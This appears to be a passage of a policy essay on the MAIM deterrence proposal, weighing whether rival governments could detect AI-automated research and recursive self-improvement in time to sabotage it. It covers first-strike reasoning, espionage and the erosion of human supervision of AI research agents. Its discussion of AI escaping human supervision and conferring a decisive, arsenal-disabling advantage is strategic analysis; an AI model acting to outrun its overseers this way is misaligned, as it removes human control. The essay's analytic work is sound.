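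He also worries that AI may advance in spurts, and that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rival had clear intelligence about it. Abecassis raises a similar worry about recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to disrupt it.

How much time the trailing state has left to act depends on when it detects the recursion. Suppose that a recursion takes six months, that analysts need three to notice it and convince their government, and that the armed forces or intelligence services need another month to prepare. That leaves two months. If the recursion takes four months, no time is left, even though it still took "months". If it takes three years, Hendrycks and Khoja's reply succeeds easily. They are right that speed alone doesn't defeat MAIM, but it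 could at the short end of their range.

Arnold also expects AI development to be scattered. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models and several more in allied European countries, many of them working across multiple sites. He thinks China would find it easier to monitor its rival, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. American agencies can study the models that Chinese firms release openly, but would find it harder to infiltrate the firms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI-assisted verification will help once development needs less centralised computing. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive after the critical thresholds have passed.

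Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is still exposed. It needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground, and most laboratories guard their secrets poorly. This is a persuasive argument that the trailing state could find something to attack, but it doesn't show that the state would know which data centre, if any, was running a recursion. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a government that mistakenly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. The government might then fire missiles at the building to uphold the deterrent.

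Visibility that depends on poor security is also fragile. The IAPS review lists policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race. One is not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see more and have less need of missiles. The leader would have to remain vulnerable to foreign spies and trust them to do nothing but observe.

The last problem Arnold raises is that the espionage that reveals how close a rival is to superintelligence can also supply the secrets needed to get there first. Each side would respond with secrecy and counterespionage, and might spread false information to make itself appear less advanced. Arnold notes that botched spying missions during the Cold War sometimes nearly caused dangerous escalation.

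Stealing models might also make an attack less likely, since a trailing state that can copy the leader's best system every few months has less reason to strike. The commenter who defended MAIM counts such theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. But a copy is less useful to a state that lacks the chips to run it at scale, and theft would help little if the leader's AI improved itself faster than the rival could steal new versions.

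### Two kinds of error and the fear of being struck first

Arnold gives an example of each mistake that poor observation could produce. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. This would be a false alarm, and sabotage in response to it could bring retaliation. Or American spies might fail to notice that China had adopted a powerful new model architecture, and do nothing while China reached superintelligence first. A government that suspects a breakthrough has to choose between the risks in this table:

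| | The rival is close to superintelligence | The rival is not close |
|---|---|---|
| **Strike now** | The strike may stop the rival, at the risk of retaliation and escalation | False alarm: an unnecessary attack, with the same risk of retaliation and escalation |
| **Wait for more evidence** | Missed warning: the rival arrives first and may dominate permanently | The state avoids a needless conflict and may learn more |

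Arnold thinks a frightened government may decide that facing retaliation would be better than being permanently dominated. He adds that the state it fears expects to be attacked and defeated if its rival believes it is close to superintelligence, so it decides that it must attack first. The rival can follow the same reasoning, and each knows that the other can.

The earlier calculation shows how quickly this could lower the standard of evidence, even if neither side learns anything new about the other's AI. With a loss of 100 from the leader's advantage, a loss of 30 from striking and an even chance of success, the trailing state had to be 60 per cent sure before a missile strike made sense. Suppose it also sees a one-in-four chance that the leader will strike first, causing a loss of 40, and believes that its own strike would remove this chance. The expected loss from holding back rises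 by 10, and the threshold falls to 40 per cent. If the leader senses this and becomes readier to strike, so that the chance rises to one in two, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

The spiral Arnold describes depends on the belief that striking first gives protection, so it is less automatic than he suggests. An attack on a data centre would leave the rival's missiles and hackers untouched, and the commenter who defended MAIM saw no reason why sabotaging a rival's project would generally prevent the rival from sabotaging one's own. If it would not, the threshold stays at 60 per cent. A leading state that expects to be attacked may have more reason to hurry than to strike, since, as Mazarr notes, a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it.

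Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that these dangers come from the race, not from MAIM. They are right that a trailing state would face Arnold's dilemma even if *Superintelligence Strategy* had never been written. But they also claim that MAIM makes the situation more stable, which it can do only if each side learns more about the other. Talks and inspections might make that possible. If the rivals announced the threats but never agreed on inspections, each would have a new reason to expect an attack and would know no more about the other than before.

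### RAND's objection and the defence of ambiguity

In the same month as the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published a critique for RAND, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted that either side could recognise the critical moment in its rival's progress. Each would therefore watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and they feared a hair-trigger balance of terror. Mazarr has since argued that there may be no such moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and many of its benefits to take years to turn into usable power.

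Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals still seem deterred. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" influence conduct without defining the word. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line such as "AGI" would be too vague, but think governments could start with an ambiguous threshold and clarify it through further talks. The IAPS review similarly observes that no one has specified what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would ever fire.

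These examples show that a leader can be wary of a red line it cannot locate, but they are much less help to the government that has to decide whether to strike. When a power grid fails or an aircraft enters foreign airspace, everyone concerned can usually see that something has happened and only has to decide how to respond. With recursion, they may not be able to tell whether it has happened. Ambiguity may discourage the leader from coming too close to the line, but the trailing state's two analysts would still disagree about whether the leader had crossed it.

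Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy on cyberattacks, set out in the American nuclear posture review of 2018, as a reason for China not to sabotage American AI. If vague nuclear threats deter serious cyberattacks well, they should also deter some of the cyberattacks that MAIM requires. How much they deter an attack depends on whether Washington would regard it as damaging enough, and MAIM's defenders can reasonably say that attacks on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder would fall well short of that.

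Rehman and his colleagues also argue that a state has little reason to halt its AI project to avoid sabotage. It would lose the project, which is roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer. If rivals threaten severe sabotage only against recursion, the leader can keep a slower and less dangerous programme, so it gains something by holding back. Even a leader that pressed on would have to spend money and effort on protection. But the answer works only if the leader believes that its rival can tell the two kinds of programme apart, since otherwise the slower programme is no safer from sabotage than the fast one.

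They add that a leader which hardens its data centres, refuses inspections and ignores repeated warnings will have confirmed its belligerent intentions. Together, these actions would be alarming. Hardening alone is weak evidence of belligerence, because companies have ordinary reasons to protect themselves against thieves and saboteurs, and some analysts, including Burdette and Demelash, recommend it to preserve peace. Mazarr makes resilience the centre of his alternative to MAIM, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry. If a leader followed their advice in good faith, a government that had adopted MAIM might think it was preparing to break out.

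### What Abecassis would change

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: the leader must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, the trailing state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it lies. The other four are that the trailing state can carry out its threat, that it is willing to, that the threatened harm outweighs what the leader stands to gain, and that the leader responds to potential harms and gains at all.

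He thinks recursion fails as a red line mainly because it comes so late. MAIM permits autonomous software development, which is only a short step from AI that could design a weapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. The trailing state would have to detect the change and respond before its rival took that step. Moving the line back to the capabilities that make recursion possible doesn't help much, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A laboratory that wants a better programming assistant will probably also get a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to extend its abilities after training. A foreign intelligence service would have to track, from outside the laboratory, advances that the developers themselves did not foresee.

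Abecassis also argues that the plan for making the red line visible is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But the state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect one. Abecassis thinks the state could avoid this problem only by threatening something other than dangerous AI projects, such as ordinary data centres or targets unconnected with AI, which would look a lot like blackmail.

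Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this directly, but parts of their essay suggest a reply. Governments already spy on each other's AI projects and have some ability to disrupt them, so a state could make a threat based on imperfect knowledge, and the threat could lead to better knowledge over time. Limited steps might persuade the leading state to negotiate before anyone threatened a missile strike. This makes the problem less circular than Abecassis claims. The period before inspectors arrive would still be the most dangerous, because the threats would be new and the evidence at its weakest.

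Abecassis's doubts about the means of attack also affect where the red line would fall. He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the rival suffer even if the project succeeds. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he had not yet seen them stop development altogether. He admits that this is a small sample, and the results of a game are limited by what its designers built into it. If sabotage only delays a project, the trailing state may have to repeat it or rely on punishment, and it would want much stronger evidence before punishing a rival.

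Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM can deter leaders only if they think their rivals regard frontier AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to domination. A government that considers AI an ordinary industry could cross the red line without knowing it exists. The two also warn that the technology keeps changing, so a threshold that both sides understand one year might mean little the next.

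Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, and could interrupt them before anyone had a dangerous system to protect. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also mean threatening projects that had done nothing unusual, and a leader with thousands of paying customers would have strong reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines with wider safety margins, but they expect inspections and other transparency measures to support those lines. Until such arrangements exist, a trailing state that adopts recursion as its trigger will have to judge from outside how much of its rival's research AI is doing.

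## Automated AI research as the trigger

Strategists propose automated AI research more often than any other trigger, because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and AI tools double its research speed while the trailing state's speed stays the same. After one year the leader would be eighteen months ahead, measured at the old rate of progress, and after two years, thirty. If the trailing state also doubled its speed on reaching the point where the leader had done so, the gap would stop growing at twelve months. The danger is therefore greatest while only one side has working automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that developers with only small differences in technical skill could end up far apart in capability and power.

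In September 2026, two American laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, published figures on how much of their research AI now does. An analyst for a rival government can start from those figures but still has to interpret them.

### Automation by degrees

The research organisation Epoch AI rates how far AI has taken over a task on a scale from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AL5 system would find a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

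A laboratory doesn't move up this scale all at once. OpenAI's agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. OpenAI sorts their work into six phases of research, also devised by Epoch: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

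The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide to the speed of research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times, if computing power did not run short first. Most of the speedup would come from automating the last few tasks, and a foreign analyst would find it very hard to tell 90 per cent from 99.

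Specialists also disagree about which point along the way matters. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three that people often confuse. AI research is automatable once AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost, even if a company keeps its human staff. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without more people or chips. An intelligence explosion, in their strict mathematical sense, would take capabilities to infinity in finite time. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last.

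Progress could also speed up greatly before any of these points is reached. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility. MAIM's defenders propose a red line at full automation, which is open to the same criticism.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the humans' total working time.

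The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved, so an alarmed analyst could mislead her government by dividing 3.1 by 4.1 and reporting that machines were doing three-quarters of OpenAI's research. OpenAI found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line correction or a rescue of the whole task, so this statistic also leaves the degree of automation unclear. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system.

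Anthropic's figures, published on 17 September, look more dramatic. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company's model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means AL4 on Epoch's scale, so a person still supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached AL3 or higher, but none had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were at work on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

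Anthropic built this index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. Using models makes it practical to rate a lot of work in the same way, but if they tend to overrate AI's contribution, the index will overstate it too. Outsiders cannot check the ratings without the records.

Two readings don't establish a trend either. An analyst who extended them in a straight line would expect Claude to lead all of Anthropic's research by about February 2028. If she assumed instead that the share kept doubling at a steady rate, she would expect it by November 2026. A government that took the second forecast seriously would have had less than two months to act on it, and the forecast concerns only AL4.

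Results on tests of research ability are more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in results the companies published, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but seldom solved complex debugging problems. These results are hard to compare with one another, and test questions differ from the problems that arise in training a real model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which examines four attempts by large language models (LLMs) at autonomous research and reports weaknesses both in carrying out research and in judging which ideas were worth pursuing.

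Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's comparison of how well Claude and human researchers decide what to do next in a research project. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Choosing a single step well is easier than directing a project for months, but if this figure kept rising, the main remaining reason to keep people involved would weaken.

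### Is progress itself faster?

More machine labour does not necessarily speed up AI research, because something other than labour may be limiting it. Public tests cannot settle this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results. AI systems' success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. That is a large gain in a skill researchers need, but only evidence from inside a company can show how much it has sped up AI development.

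The broadest public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 tests into one score (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Epoch believes scores began to follow a faster trend in early 2024. An analyst who saw later scores stay on that trend would probably report steady progress and advise her government to wait.

Anthropic likewise found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. In November, METR published a more worrying estimate after working with the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic had let METR's reviewers interview staff and see test scores for unreleased models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Using the company's own index of test results, METR calculated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence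 interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the gain to the use of AI in research but stressed that this share was very uncertain, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

The two findings are compatible, since 1.9 is slightly less than 2 and the interval includes values above and below 2. But a head of government will probably feel safer hearing "no sustained doubling" than "almost twice as fast, and possibly nearly three times".

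METR's estimate would be harder to reconcile with a steady trend in Epoch's index, though several things could explain the difference. A company that is catching up could double its own pace without changing the best score in the field. METR also saw models that the public had not. METR warned that its estimate might be too high, because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if automation spreads to more research tasks.

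Staff opinions are even less reliable. In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR had already found that the survey in the February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. An intelligence service that intercepted one of these polls might mistake it for the truth behind the cautious public figures, even though such polls are some of the weakest evidence available.

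In the spring, Todd doubted that a new acceleration had begun. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. METR's estimate is evidence against that view, at least for one company.

### When the feedback would sustain itself

Research that goes twice as fast can still depend on more staff and chips each year. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to produce enough further improvement by itself. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three quantities:

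return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 per cent change in another. The paper sets the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms (how little compute a developer needs to train a model of a given ability) have both roughly tripled each year. It estimates the last quantity at about 6.5, using a measure of capability based on Epoch's index. The middle quantity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. In practice, a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

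The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very unlikely, but even if it were true, it would mean a compound gain of only 9 per cent per point. They conclude that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself at present but is probably getting stronger.

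This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that. Changing only this input, and still assuming that research effort triples each year, gives these thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per index point | Is 9 per cent enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | No |
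| 3-fold (the figure Cunningham and colleagues use) | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | No |
| 10-fold | 7% | Yes |

The tenfold estimate covers the whole process of making a model, while the threefold one covers only the first stage of training. An analyst could defend using either, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. The calculation is just as sensitive to the productivity estimate. Replacing the engineers' fourfold gain with the twelvefold one from the Slack polls, spread over the same 16 points, would put the result just above the 15 per cent threshold. That would exaggerate the effect, because the models employees were using in October probably scored higher than Opus 4.8, and because labour is only part of what research needs.

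Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a further reason why the start would be hard to recognise. He treats AI self-improvement much like an epidemic and calculates a reproduction number. He multiplies the amount by which a gain in AI raises later research productivity by the share of that benefit that survives testing and development, then divides the result by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains build on one another from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1.

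Near the threshold, growth would be very slow. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.1, a gain takes six months to come back as better research tools, and without feedback its effect would fade by nearly two-thirds in a year. In Burtsev's model, a small gain would then grow by only about 7 per cent a year, which nobody would notice among the usual ups and downs of AI progress. It is just as easy to mistake fast progress for growth above the threshold, because a company can advance very fast by buying more chips and hiring more people while its reproduction number stays below 1. Epoch dates the current faster trend to early 2024, well before agents were doing much of the laboratories' research, so quick progress clearly has other causes.

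Burtsev also shows that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none does alone, because improvements spread through shared tools, publications and staff who change jobs. If that happened, a trailing state could correctly judge each project harmless and still face runaway progress. It would have no obvious target, and some of the laboratories involved might be its own.

An acceleration might also be short-lived or confined to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems that have easily checked answers, such as those in software and mathematics. They describe growth spurts that end when progress reaches a part of the work where AI helps less, or when compute runs short. Neutralising a nuclear arsenal would require sensors, weapons and dependable military planning as well as better code, so even a real and rapid acceleration would not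 prove that a disabling advantage was coming.

### What outsiders cannot see

A laboratory's public products may be weaker than its internal models. Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, and OpenAI disclosed in September that it had paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release. A foreign analyst who tests only public products can therefore establish a minimum for a laboratory's capabilities, but has no reliable way to estimate how far its internal models exceed it.

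The use of a model inside the company is even less visible. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power OpenAI allocated to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Its researchers moved much of the freed capacity to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so the total hardly changed. A satellite measuring heat from the data centres would probably have detected nothing unusual. Moving the same number of chips from ordinary experiments to automated research would be equally hard to detect.

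Satellites would not detect the end of human supervision either. A spy might report that staff had stopped checking the agents' work, but they could have stopped because the work was routine or because everyone was behind schedule.

Companies also limit what their own reviewers can publish. Anthropic removed from METR's November study most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR admitted that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Withholding them is a sensible way to slow the spread of dangerous methods, but a suspicious government could take it as a sign that the true figure was worse.

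*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and those releases are patchy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, which should rise as machines take over work from staff. So far, Cunningham and colleagues find almost no data on what laboratories spend on running AI for research. A foreign intelligence service could try to steal such figures, but it would have trouble interpreting them without knowing what is normal for a harmless laboratory.

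### How near the insiders think it is

People at the leading AI companies increasingly talk as if automated research were a few years away. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the new dangers of accelerating AI progress. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that he called on companies to slow down voluntarily and wanted mandatory safety rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported in May that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

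Other forecasters have been less convinced. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 on the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The typical expert put the chance at 20 per cent, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, put it at 8 per cent. The survey is old by the standards of this field, and its question differs from Clark's.

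Dates from insiders could matter to a rival government because it can't get a date from the technology itself. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies miss targets, but a nervous government might treat this one as a deadline. As the earlier calculation showed, a state that expects a strike to stop working soon will act on weaker evidence. The public calls for a slowdown could have a similar effect. An analyst in Beijing might take them as proof that the danger is real, or she might suspect the companies of inflating their own importance.

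### Applying the three tests

Automated research is only partly visible from outside. In 2026 the best evidence of it came from voluntary announcements by American companies, which could stop making them at any time. If the announcements stopped, a rival would have to decide whether research had reached a dangerous stage or a company's lawyers had merely become more cautious.

Most of the signs also do little to distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones. Almost any well-run laboratory with good coding agents will use them heavily. If 95 per cent of dangerous projects and 90 per cent of harmless ones do so, observing heavy use raises the probability that a project is dangerous from 5 per cent to only 5.3 per cent. Continued acceleration in progress without extra staff or compute would be much stronger evidence, but a government would need the company's internal records to establish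 it. Even then, it would have to show that the gains would carry over into military power.

Finally, the evidence would have to come early enough to act on. METR had Anthropic's cooperation, access to unreleased models and interviews with staff, and it still published its estimate about thirteen months after the start of the period it measured. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, Anthropic had by then made about two years of progress at the old rate. A foreign intelligence service would have had to reach the same finding sooner, with much less help, to leave its government time to prepare a strike.

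## A government superintelligence project, announced or concealed

A state-run superintelligence project would be better evidence of Washington's intentions than OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, which mainly help a rival judge how fast American AI is improving. A company needs customers, whereas a government that took charge of the research might want it mainly for military use. Mueller doubts that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory, which gives a rival one reason to relax, but that reason would be weaker if the government ran the project. The Debs and Monteiro model of secret arming also fits a government project better than a commercial one.

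A government superintelligence project is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That project had a huge budget, military authority and thousands of scientists, but the US Army named it after its engineers' office in Manhattan because a dull name would attract less attention. A foreign analyst who hears of an American "superintelligence" initiative should therefore judge it less by its name than by its money, legal powers and research.

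### What Washington has announced

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot fund or order such a programme itself, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also recommended long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority rating for their supplies, which would oblige manufacturers to fill those orders first. A month later, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea had not yet significantly influenced American military and industrial policy. These practical measures are probably the most useful part of the recommendation for a foreign analyst, because a priority rating would be much stronger evidence of a crash programme than a speech calling for one.

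President Trump made the same comparison in November 2025, in the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission. The order told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one platform, and to use AI there to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department has authority over its own laboratories, but the companies with the strongest models take part by agreement. The order provided no new money. In December the department announced investments of just over $320 million, while the four largest American cloud companies had announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

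The Genesis Mission is a real research programme whose stated purpose is scientific discovery. A suspicious analyst could still worry that the Department of Energy, which runs it, also maintains America's nuclear weapons, and that better chips and automated laboratories might help someone build AGI later. These are reasons to keep watching the programme, but they are hardly evidence that it is about to produce a disabling advantage.

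The reported terms of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence do not commit the government to building superintelligence, despite the alarming name. Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. If the companies keep their promises, the Accord might even slow them down slightly.

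Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. This appointment is harder to interpret. Trump had said that he would name someone to oversee the Accord, so the Force could be a supervisory body. But an intelligence chief could also plausibly run a secret programme or watch foreign ones. To judge whether the appointment mattered, other governments would have to find out what budget and legal powers Clayton had, and whether anyone working for him was building a model.

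### Is China pursuing AGI?

An American analyst looking at China has the opposite difficulty, because Chinese leaders talk much less about racing to AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not yet the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

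There is good evidence that China's central government cares more about putting AI to use than about building AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI, which Chinese state television reported under a headline calling for an "application-oriented approach" (AEI, *China's AI Strategy*). The AI+ Action Plan that followed in August was largely about spreading AI through the economy. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI.

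Even the official Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous, because it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does several kinds of task without necessarily matching a person at them. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, the believer argues that a Politburo statement containing the term must have referred at least partly to human-level AI, since everyone was discussing it at the time. The sceptic replies that the *People's Daily* later explained the term in its more modest sense and described the technology as at an early stage. An intelligence service that intercepted a secret document containing the term would face the same ambiguity, and its translation could determine whether the document sounded like a plan to dominate the world.

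CSET maintains that China has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI, in response to articles by Eric Schmidt, one of MAIM's proposers, and Jack Shanahan. It accepts that China is ahead in spreading AI across society, but also describes projects in Wuhan that expose AI to real-world problems as a route to general intelligence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* likewise describes Chinese work on machines that would improve by acting in the physical world, based on a different theory of intelligence from the one that guides American labs.

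These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A government can put most of its effort into useful applications while some of its institutes pursue AGI, and officials can take AGI more seriously as the technology improves. The statements from 2025 are also weaker evidence of Beijing's current priorities than CNAS's August 2026 finding that AGI is becoming a higher priority. But the disagreement still matters to anyone watching for a trigger. If American agencies look only for one giant project modelled on an American laboratory, they may miss an AGI programme that grows out of robotics work in several cities. They could also mistake an ordinary robotics subsidy for an AGI programme.

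### How players responded to a Chinese moonshot

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise removed much of this ambiguity. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. Participants advised the US president in discussions led by a simulated national security adviser. They first received American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

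The players learned of a decision, a budget and a deadline from the reports, which is probably more than a real government would know. But they still had to judge whether the technical claims were true. A government can set a one-year deadline without having a method for meeting it, and an American company that wants public money has an obvious reason to call its latest model AGI.

Many of the recommendations concerned American capacity. Players often wanted capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give laboratories access to proprietary or even classified data. They wanted the government to better understand frontier AI at home and abroad and to have a framework for working with AI companies. They also wanted officials to be able to quickly assess whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

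The players disagreed most about that advantage. Those who believed in it favoured a more aggressive response, even if it bypassed the government's usual procedures. Players' views on it also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also disagreed about AI safety. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's. Those who stressed safety were prepared to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

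How much time the players thought they had depended partly on what they meant by AGI. The president might have years to adapt if it meant a program that could do most office work, but only weeks if it meant a machine that could soon disarm the country. Six runs of a game cannot show how often a real government would choose an aggressive response, but they suggest that its advisers would still disagree about what to do even with clear intelligence about a rival's plans.

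Chinese officials could face a similar decision if an American company made the request described in the second turn. They might conclude that Washington was about to take over America's best laboratory, even if the company only wanted a subsidy or cheaper electricity.

### Why a race might invite an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence creates the danger it is meant to prevent. If superintelligence would bring the decisive military advantage that advocates of racing expect, and China knows this, an American project threatens China's survival and gives China a reason to attack. China might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, since the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange.

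They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing towards it, and the United States would have lost its main reason to race.
- It might conceal its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work, because rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.
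- China might think that it had a good enough chance of winning to make an attack unnecessary. That would require a very close race, with no spare time for making the AI safe.

Strict security would not remove the risk of a strike. If it stops China from keeping up by theft, China may see force as its only option. It would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, making the project easier to destroy in a single strike.

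The second of the three possibilities is more plausible than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Automated research is hard to detect, so outsiders can discover that a large project exists and still not know how close it is to success. A rival that knew about the buildings could misjudge the date of success by years. This would hardly reassure the leader, though, because the rival's estimate could be too early as well as too late.

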